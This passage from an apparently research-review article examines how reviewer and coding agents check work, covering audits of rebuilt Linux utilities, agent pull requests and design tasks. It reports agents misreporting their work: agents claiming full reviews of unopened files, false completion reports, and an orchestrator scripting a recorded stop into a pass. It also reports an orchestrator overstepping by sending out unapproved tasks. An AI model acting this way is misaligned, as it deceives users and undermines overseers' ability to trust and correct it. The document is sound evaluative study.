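These faults were designed to be hard to find. Almost three quarters of the faulty versions failed only one reference test, though the typical application had 679. This may be why the results are much worse than those of Sion and April, whose fresh copies of Claude caught over 90% of the faults planted in three small web services. But the specifications were more helpful than most manuals. When Egashira and colleagues replaced them with the developers' own documentation for 30 of the applications, the share of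 faulty versions that Sol caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Some of the broken requirements probably weren't in the documentation, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol. The agents in the Linux study, however, had to derive their tests from this kind of document.

### Building real software with `make`

The clearest failure was `make`. It passed all of the agents' tests and more than 20 audit rounds, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program.

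Shafique and colleagues used it to build the Linux kernel in three configurations (tiny, default and full) and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL, SQLite, OpenSSL and FFmpeg. The builds exposed several missing and incomplete features, and repairing them took about another week.

Real projects are good evidence because their developers wrote the build instructions without knowing the agents' checklist, so a misreading in the checklist doesn't carry over into the test. Building a real project also combines many features of `make` in one run, whereas a test for one checklist entry may use a feature only by itself. The two requirements that together locked a user out of the website were a small example, since each worked on its own. The study doesn't report how many of the faults in `make` came from combinations of features and how many came from single features that hardly worked.

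As further outside checks, the researchers tested programs by hand and ran the public projects' test suites. When the manual contradicted itself or disagreed with those tests, the operator could run the same input on the original program to see what it did.

A team writing new software has no original program to consult and no existing packages to build, so it would have to collect realistic tasks from future users, preferably people who haven't seen the checklist. Even then, a feature that none of the tasks needs would go unchecked, much as the public tests for `grep` missed an entire option.

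### Fewer crashes than the human-written versions

The study mainly tested how reliable the finished programs are, and the agents' versions did better. The researchers used fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of random or randomly altered input and counts the crashes and hangs. They found 24 distinct failures, 19 in the human-written versions and 5 in the agents' versions. Three of those 5 came from existing libraries that the human-written versions also use.

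This is a good result, but fuzz testing measures something different from the audit. It doesn't check whether the output is right, so an option that does nothing passes. A missing feature can even prevent a crash. The human-written version of `dash`, a command shell, crashed on an odd nested expression. The agents' version can't process such expressions, so it reports a syntax error instead of crashing. The agents' version of `tnftp`, a file-transfer program, avoids another crash by never adopting the user's language settings, but it silently discards any accented letters typed at its prompt.

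In other cases, the agents' design was better. For instance, their `make` limits how deeply one definition can refer to others, while the human-written version crashes when a definition calls itself indirectly. The count of 19 to 5 is therefore reasonable evidence that the agents' code is robust, but not that it is complete. The researchers also stress that quality depended heavily on the prompts and on the person in charge.

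### A false finding in `grep`

Several audit rounds reported faults that did not exist. In one, the auditor decided that `grep` should reject a negative line limit after `-m`, although the manual gives −1 a meaning. The coding agent made the change. The next auditor read the manual again, recognized the mistake and had it reversed.

Models also invented requirements in Jin and Chen's controlled tests, but the only harm there was a wrong verdict, while here the mistake briefly broke a working feature. Jin and Chen propose making reviewers quote the violated clause, which would probably have prevented this mistake because the relevant sentence permits what the auditor wanted to forbid. The manual mentions only −1, so if the auditor had asked what `grep` should do with −5, it would have been right to refer the question to a person.

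The second auditor caught the error partly because it went back to the manual. If it had only checked whether the coding agent had dealt with the previous auditor's findings, it would have confirmed the change.

### What further audit rounds add

Small programs such as `tac`, which prints a file's lines in reverse order, needed only a few audit rounds. Larger ones needed many, because later auditors found faults that earlier ones had missed or that repairs had introduced. Security audits also took repeated rounds. In `less`, a resource leak was repaired after one round, auditors found the same leak in three other places in the next, and they found the last instance two rounds later. Shafique and colleagues recommend that an auditor who finds one such fault search for similar code immediately.

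Two other projects published the number of findings in each round. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, had Claude agents use a seven-point checklist to check eight instruction files, about 7,150 lines in all, for a team of AI agents. Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, had an agent rework part of a program of more than 700,000 lines. Fresh sessions of the same agent then compared the code with a specification that stayed fixed.

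| Project | Findings in each round |
|---|---|
| Calboreanu | 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1, 0 |
| Abenhaïm | 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0, 0 |

Fault counts fall unevenly from round to round, so a low count is a poor reason to stop. Abenhaïm's fifth round found only two faults, but the later rounds found another 62, though the repairs may have introduced some of these.

The most serious fault in Calboreanu's audit turned up only in the eighth round. One agent's instructions told it to write a field called `priority_score`, while the next agent's told it to read `fix_priority`. The first rounds examined one file at a time and could not have revealed the mismatch, but the sixth and seventh covered all eight files and apparently did not reveal it either. Calboreanu stopped after one clean round but recommends waiting for two in a row.

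Abenhaïm did wait for two, and about thirty later sessions of use revealed no bugs. This is encouraging, but it is a single case from someone whose company distributes the agent, and no independent reviewer checked whether all 116 corrections were necessary. Neither project tested whether one more thorough round would have done as well.

Two clean rounds guard against chance oversights, but they help much less if every auditor accepts the same weak evidence. If each of the four audits of `less` had an independent 10% chance of noticing each of the eleven unused options, the probability of missing all eleven every time would be 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. This calculation would be misleading if the audits had already caught many other unused options, but the study mentions none. The auditors' real chance of noticing each option was therefore probably even lower, or they kept making the same mistake.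 In either case, a test that compares the screen with and without the option would be more useful than a fifth round.

An auditor may also have skipped part of the material. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of their reviews.

More rounds also produce more false alarms. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code and text and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. One review found 53% of the errors and raised 5.2 false alarms per piece. Adding a second review after an exchange of questions and answers increased these figures to 61% and 8.5. When the second reviewer started afresh instead, they were 62% and 9.7. The reviewers had no checklist, and nobody repaired anything between rounds. In the Linux study, repairs gave later auditors new faults to find, so extra rounds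 may have been more useful there.

It is also uncertain whether reviewing in a fresh session helps. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found that a review in a fresh session had an F1 of 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly worse than the fresh-session review.

A second review may catch more errors if a different model does it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the work found a combined 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than this mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The raw answers from the same-model sessions no longer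 exist, which makes these comparisons less reliable.

### A reviewer with a fixed list of defects

The Linux auditor worked from a list of what each program must do, while the reviewer in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) works from a list of common defects. This workflow for Claude Code starts with a record of the user's decision, followed by a specification, a plan, a list of tasks and then the work. A reviewer agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects for its stage, and the user must then approve the document before the next stage begins. The reviewer can read files but not change them, and is instructed to expect "no defect found" most of the time.

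Abdo and Brom recovered 111 reviewer reports on 20 documents. The reports contain 508 findings, 75 of which the reviewer classed as blocking, meaning that the agent in charge had to fix them before handing over the document. The first review of 15 of the 20 documents contained at least one. The reviewer cited these defects most often in its blocking findings:

| Stage | Defect | Citations |
|---|---|---|
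| Specification | A technical claim without proof | 15 |
| Specification | A subjective criterion for accepting the work | 11 |
| Tasks | A check that nobody can run as written | 9 |
| Specification | A decision from the earlier record that the specification doesn't cover | 8 |

The last row describes a requirement lost between two documents, as happened with Mars Polar Lander. The reviewer made a similar complaint three times about plans that had no step for a criterion in the specification. The second and third rows concern requirements that a later auditor could not check, which are much easier to fix before anyone writes code.

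Only 5 of the 111 reports were clean, despite the instruction to expect clean reports. The drafts may have been poor, or the reviewer may have tended to report problems regardless of quality. Nobody checked whether the findings were real defects, so it's unclear from the study which explanation is right.

As in the Linux study, a report without serious findings did not mean the document was finished. In the three projects for which at least some of the main transcripts survive, the orchestrator (the agent in charge) ordered 51 repeat reviews that the workflow did not call for. Thirty of them followed a report with no blocking finding, and six of those found one. The orchestrator had revised the documents in between, so some of these defects may have been new.

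The reviewer was also less independent than intended. It should have received only the document's location and the stage name, but in 39 of the 81 recorded prompts, the orchestrator added other text, such as summaries of earlier findings and claims that it had fixed them. A reviewer told beforehand that problems were fixed may check the document less closely.

The workflow also has a simple form of backward tracing. After each group of tasks, the orchestrator compares the files that changed with the files the tasks had declared. It found undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Cloud-storage sync software caused six of these, and an agent carrying out a task caused only one. The rules required work to stop all 11 times, but the check stopped it only four times. In one other case, the orchestrator recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script altered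 the wrong row, so the original entry survived.

The study covers only nine features in seven projects, five of which produced books, a research dossier or the paper itself rather than software. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and they did not compare it with a workflow that had no reviewer. The study is more useful for showing how such controls fail than for measuring how well they work.

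In one book project, the orchestrator misread a message from the user as permission to replace the figures in a chapter and added four tasks to a list the user had already approved. The reviewer correctly reported that nobody had approved the new tasks. The orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes without asking the user, who later objected and had the figures restored.

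## Evidence in agent-written pull requests, audits and design files

A reviewer can fill the evidence cell in a traceability matrix by copying a coding agent's claim of completion, without looking at the program. The claim may be false, as some were in the Linux study, but the row looks the same as one that somebody checked. Three studies published between September and November 2026 examine the evidence that agents leave in code changes, file reviews and graphic design.

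### The V-model

The V-model is a V-shaped diagram of a development project. The left arm runs down from the users' needs to the detailed design, and implementation is at the bottom. The right arm runs up through the tests, from the smallest parts to the whole system. Each step on the left has a matching check at the same height on the right.

| Building work | Matching check | In the password-reset feature |
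|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Acceptance test | The link should expire after 30 minutes; a user tries an old link, and the site refuses it |
| System design | System test | The site relies on an outside mail service; someone requests a reset on the running site and receives the email |
| Architecture | Integration test | `request_reset` passes an address and a link to `mail.send`; a test runs the two together |
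| Module design | Unit test | `complete_reset` deletes a used token; a test calls it twice with the same token |

*High level SE Process Overview*, a page by the US Federal Highway Administration, separates testing from a final step called validation. The team first tests the system against its requirements, then checks whether it meets the needs behind them. The website that locked people out after five wrong passwords would pass its tests for R6 and R7 but fail validation.

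### Building work without a matching check

A pull request is a proposed code change, with a description, that its author submits for others to review. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) used the V-model to assess whether pull requests contain evidence of the right checks. They scored 3,648 pull requests submitted to public projects by five coding agents, including OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code.

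1. A program extracts plain facts from each pull request: which files changed, whether any of them are tests, whether the automatic checks passed, and whether the request links to an issue (a written problem report or feature request).
2. A language model, Qwen3 32B, receives these facts with the changed code and judges the first three pairs in the table. It has to cite files or other material from the pull request. If the cited material isn't there, the program marks the pair "unverified", much like the rule that turns a verdict without evidence into "unknown".
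3. A fixed rule decides the fourth pair. If the code of a module changed and the pull request contains a test file, the pair counts as matched. An older test file with a similar name is also enough.

"Build-only" means the pull request shows the building work but no matching check. For requirements, the building work is just a statement of what the change is for. The rates below exclude pairs that don't apply, such as unit tests for a documentation change.

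| Pair | Decided by | Build-only | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and acceptance test | Model | 71.6% | 4% |
| System design and system test | Model | 50.9% | 32% |
| Architecture and integration test | Model | 57.4% | 60% |
| Module design and unit test | Rule | 37.2% | 44% |

The last column gives good reason to doubt the obvious reading of these results, that agents test their functions fairly often but seldom show that they have met the requirement. Two people labelled 25 of the pull requests, then settled their disagreements with the first author. VeeReview's label for the requirements pair was the same as theirs for only one of the 25. In 16 cases the people found a matching check where VeeReview found none, and VeeReview never classified this pair as matched.

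The human labels are not reliable either. The two raters had a Cohen's kappa of 0.154 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), below the minimum of 0.61 that Dautovi and Wu had set. Despite an instruction not to consider whether the project had accepted a pull request, one rater found a matching acceptance check in 20 of the 21 accepted pull requests and in 1 of the 4 others.

Part of the trouble may be that acceptance evidence has no settled definition. The model's instructions list closing the issue as an example, but in a worked example in the paper, a link to the issue only states the requirement, and the check needs separate evidence. The instructions also tell the model to argue first that the check is missing, while the rule for unit tests accepts any file with a similar name. So some of the difference between 71.6% and 37.2% probably comes from a strict judge and a lenient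 rule.

The model's verdicts also depended partly on chance. When Dautovi and Wu used the model to score 19 pull requests three times each, the results differed in a quarter of the comparisons between runs, while the rule always gave the same result for a given pull request.

VeeReview compared 1,454 pairs of agent and human pull requests from the same projects and found, contrary to expectation, that agents left less work unchecked than people did. The build-only rate on requirements was 64.8% for agents and 74.0% for people. But agents also linked an issue more than twice as often, and a model that reads the pull request may rate it higher because it is well presented. Agents led by 16 to 18 percentage points in matched pairs judged by the model, and by 6 points in those judged by the rule. Adjusting for linked issues, tests and size reduced the lead to between 7 and 11 points with the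 model and eliminated it with the rule.

### A test that the judge overlooked

Dautovi and Wu also compared some of the model's explanations with the extracted facts. In 77 of them, the model wrote that the author had added no test, but in 21 of these cases (27%) the pull request contained a test file. Some of these 21 explanations may have meant that there was no test of the right kind, but as written, all 21 contradict the extracted facts.

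The citation check could not catch this mistake because a claim that something is absent has no file to cite. The prompt told the model to accept the extracted facts, but its only specific warning about tests was against the opposite error, claiming a test that doesn't exist. A program could catch false claims of absence by searching the list of changed files.

### Descriptions and work reports

An agent's own description of its changes is even weaker evidence. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 agent-written pull requests with the changes themselves and classed only 1.7% as highly inconsistent. Among 432 descriptions that people had judged at least partly inconsistent, the most common fault (45.4%) was claiming a change the agent had not made.

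The 1.7% is a poor estimate of how often descriptions are false. It comes from rough signals, such as whether the length of the description fits the size of the change and whether the kinds of file it mentions were changed. A description saying that reset links expire would probably pass these checks even if the code only stored the expiry time.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with the records of the work and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In one case, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist. But the routine discarded every instruction it received because each one began with a comment, and the user discovered the problem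 by restarting the server. A reviewer who looked only for a matching change in the code would have confirmed the report, because the agent had made the edit it described.

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra look for unfaithful claims. When it had a list of common kinds of false claim and checked each statement against the record, its average F1 for faithful and unfaithful reports was 93%, about 13 points higher than when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

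### Files that the reviewer never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the study in which agents left files unread in about two thirds of their reviews, also records what the agents reported to the user about the unread files.

The researchers gave 12 models five tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a review of a cloud configuration, a release check of a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan based on 519 documents. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini refused the three code tasks. In the prompts, the researchers asked the agents to state how they had scoped their reviews. For the eight proprietary models, they confirmed that each task's files would all fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once).

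A program then checked the log of every tool the agent had used and counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file had reached the model. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files and judged whether the report disclosed that files were unopened, didn't mention it, or falsely described the review as complete.

| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete: gap admitted | Incomplete: gap unmentioned | Incomplete: full review claimed |
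|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
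| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews. Overall, 80% of these hid the gap in one way or the other. In the most extreme published example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported reading them all in full.

A report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. In one security audit, GPT-5.6 Terra opened 75 of the 100 files. Its report listed the areas it had covered, including every registered route and the handling of sensitive data, but didn't mention the 25 unopened files, most of which were in the service layer. In a release check, the same model truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it hadn't opened 85 of them.

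A language-model reviewer can state honestly how much it has read. In one check of 240 proofs, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 line by line, broke that number down by folder, and called the unread proofs in the largest folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

The researchers planted defects in each set of files. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects, those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%, and those that admitted a gap missed 77%. Candour is therefore no sign of a thorough review, but users of the agents that admitted a gap knew they still had something to check.

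In a second experiment, requiring the agents to delegate part of the reading to helper agents raised the share of planted defects that the six models reported from 50% to 70%. The number of misleading reviews, meaning incomplete reviews that hid the gap, fell from 276 to 183 out of 600. It fell because far fewer reviews were incomplete, although the share of incomplete reviews that hid the gap rose from 81% to 94%.

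These rates apply to demanding tasks. The researchers designed the file collections to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. Smaller reviews may well go better. However, a file counted as opened if the agent read just one line, which is a lenient standard. In 18% of the reviews where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines.

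### Why "unaddressed" needs a record of the search

A reviewer can support a verdict of "met" by citing a few lines of code that anyone can look up, but a verdict of "unaddressed" covers every place where the feature could be. Suppose a reviewer opens 75 of a website's 100 files, finds nothing that ends a user's sessions and reports R5 as unaddressed. If the feature does exist in one file, and the reviewer picked files without regard to it, there is a 25% chance that the reviewer never opened that file. A sensible choice of files would lower that chance, but the programmer needs a list of the opened files to judge the choice.

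The list of what the reviewer examined should come from its tool logs, since the reviewer's own account is often wrong. The list should include the version of the code, the files in scope, the search terms and their results, the files opened, and a reason for each file left out. A program can then find the files in scope that the reviewer did not open. If any of those files has no reason listed, the verdict should be "undetermined".

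In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) describe a system that could supply such a record. It turns the log of an agent's session into a graph that links each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it. They demonstrate it on examples from data analysis and coding.

VeeReview's "build-only" label also means only that the program found no evidence of other checks in the material it could retrieve. Dautovi and Wu acknowledge that someone may have checked the change elsewhere without leaving a trace in the pull request.

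Even a complete search record doesn't prove that the reviewer understood what it read. In the security audit with 25 unopened files, Terra missed two of the four planted defects, although it had read both relevant files in full. One of these defects was a log that kept users' password-reset links, the same flaw as in line 9 of the password-reset code.

The study also describes runs in which a model received a single faulty proof to approve. In some of them, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved the proof. It also wrote that every step had a justification, though the faulty one had none. Requiring the model to quote each step exactly would expose this kind of substitution, because a program could compare the quotations with the file.

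### Active requirements and the right version

A search record shows where the reviewer looked, but the reviewer may still have checked an outdated requirement or an old file. This happens easily in graphic design, where clients change their minds as they see drafts. *DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tested two agents on 35 design briefs for work such as packaging and advertising, with some briefs repeated in different settings to make 43 tasks. After each draft, the agents received the next piece of scripted client feedback, if there was any.

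Pan and Wang propose four questions for each requirement:

1. *Is the requirement active?* The client may have replaced it, or it may depend on a choice that nobody has made yet. The reviewer may exclude it only with a stated reason.
2. *Which file, in which version, is relevant?* An older draft doesn't count as the requested version, and neither does a diagnostic image that the agent made for its own checks.
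3. *What changed, and what stayed the same?* The reviewer looks for the requested edit and also checks everything that the client wanted to keep.
4. *What supports the decision?* The reviewer records the kind of evidence and any open question.

A superseded requirement is one that a later decision has replaced. In the earlier example, where R2's limit changed from 30 minutes to 15, a test of the old limit would no longer support the requirement. Deleting the old row would hide the reason for the change. It is better to keep the row, name the decision that replaced it, and mark it as superseded so that nobody counts its evidence.

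Feedback can also trigger a conditional requirement. One packaging brief called for five product designs once the client had chosen a direction. The client then chose a direction and asked for a different shade of lime green. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, corrected the colour on its sample of two products, while Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, delivered all five. Codex's work looks incomplete against the brief, but the test program had also told both agents to apply only the requested change. The reviewer would have to decide which instruction takes priority before giving a verdict.

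In another case, the client asked the two agents to keep the second version of a gift box and restore the spacing of a display stand from the first version. The request was faulty because neither agent had produced a new image after version one, and both asked the client about the missing material. A reviewer who simply marked the revision "unaddressed" would blame the agents for the client's error.

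### Facts, assertions, judgments and acceptance

For the fourth question, Pan and Wang separate four kinds of evidence:

- An *observed fact* is something that a program can read from the files, such as their number, format and size. In one task, Codex's preview was identical to the client's original, byte for byte, which proves that it contained no edit.
- An *author's assertion* is what the agent says about its work.
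- A *model judgment* is a language model's opinion on whether the files meet the requirement.
- *Expert acceptance* is approval by someone qualified to give it, such as the client or a print specialist.

An observed fact is reliable evidence but often covers only part of a requirement. One client wanted white ink printed beneath the text on the back of a package. Claude's PDF contains a colour channel called "White", but that doesn't show the requirement is met, because the channel could be in the wrong place. Similarly, a program can accept an option and never use it.

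An agent's claims about its work can mislead the model judging it. In an earlier test that Pan and Wang summarize, researchers deleted an agent's finished images but left its notes reporting success in the folder. The judging model gave the missing work 5 out of 5. A second judge, which received only the design files and independently collected facts, gave it 0. The original records of the first judge's scores no longer exist, so the result is useful as a warning but not as a measurement.

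Judgments also change with the instructions. In one text-only task, two agents scored 16 and 68 out of 100, but both scored 100 when a model judged the same answers by rules suited to a written report.

### Complete files, unmet requirements

Codex finished all 43 tasks. Claude finished 35 and reached the 60-minute limit on the other eight. Codex had an image generator, while Claude had to produce its designs with code, so this isn't a comparison of the models alone.

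On the 32 main tasks, every finished set of files got full marks in the structural check, which covers properties such as format and size. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether the files met each requirement. On the 28 of these tasks that both agents finished, it found at least one violation in 11 of Codex's results and 5 of Claude's.

The structural check was too weak to show that the work had been delivered. In one task, neither agent exported any image for the third version, yet both got full marks. Both had told the client that they had not made the revision.

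The violations are also uncertain. One client chose a direction for a campaign, which should have activated a requirement for six final images. Codex revised its draft board, and Gemini, the judge, ruled that the requirement did not apply yet on the grounds that the client had not chosen. Claude delivered six images, marking one provisional because the supplied photographs did not show the part in question, and Gemini ruled that it had violated the requirement. Codex delivered less but got the better verdict because Gemini treated the requirement as active only for Claude.

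No design expert assessed the work, so the study doesn't measure how much of it a client would have accepted. Pan and Wang directly inspected both agents' versions of only eight tasks, which they chose for illustration. Their four questions are a sensible procedure for a reviewer, but nobody has yet shown that a model can apply them reliably.

### One row, filled twice

Suppose that a coding agent carries out the change of R2 to 15 minutes. It edits the number in line 6 and updates T3, the test of the stored expiry time, but the code still never compares that time with the clock. Here are two ways to fill in the row for the same code:

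| Cell | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | "Reset links expire" | R2 as changed on 2 June: the link stops working 15 minutes after issue; replaces the 30-minute limit |
| Version checked | Not stated | The code as saved on 3 June |
| Author's assertion | "Links now expire after 15 minutes. All tests pass." | The same statement, marked as the agent's claim |
| Observed facts | Line 6 contains the number 15; T3 passes | Line 6 stores the time; in a new test, a link still changed the password 16 minutes after issue |
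| Search | "Reviewed the whole codebase" | The tool log shows that the reviewer opened all four files that use reset records; none compares the expiry time with the clock |
| Verdict | Met | Partly met |
| Acceptance | Blank | The owner has not accepted the feature; waiting for the repair |

The new test provides most of the evidence in the second version, because anyone can rerun it without trusting the agent or the reviewer. After the repair, the reviewer should also try a 14-minute-old link, because code that refuses every link would otherwise pass.
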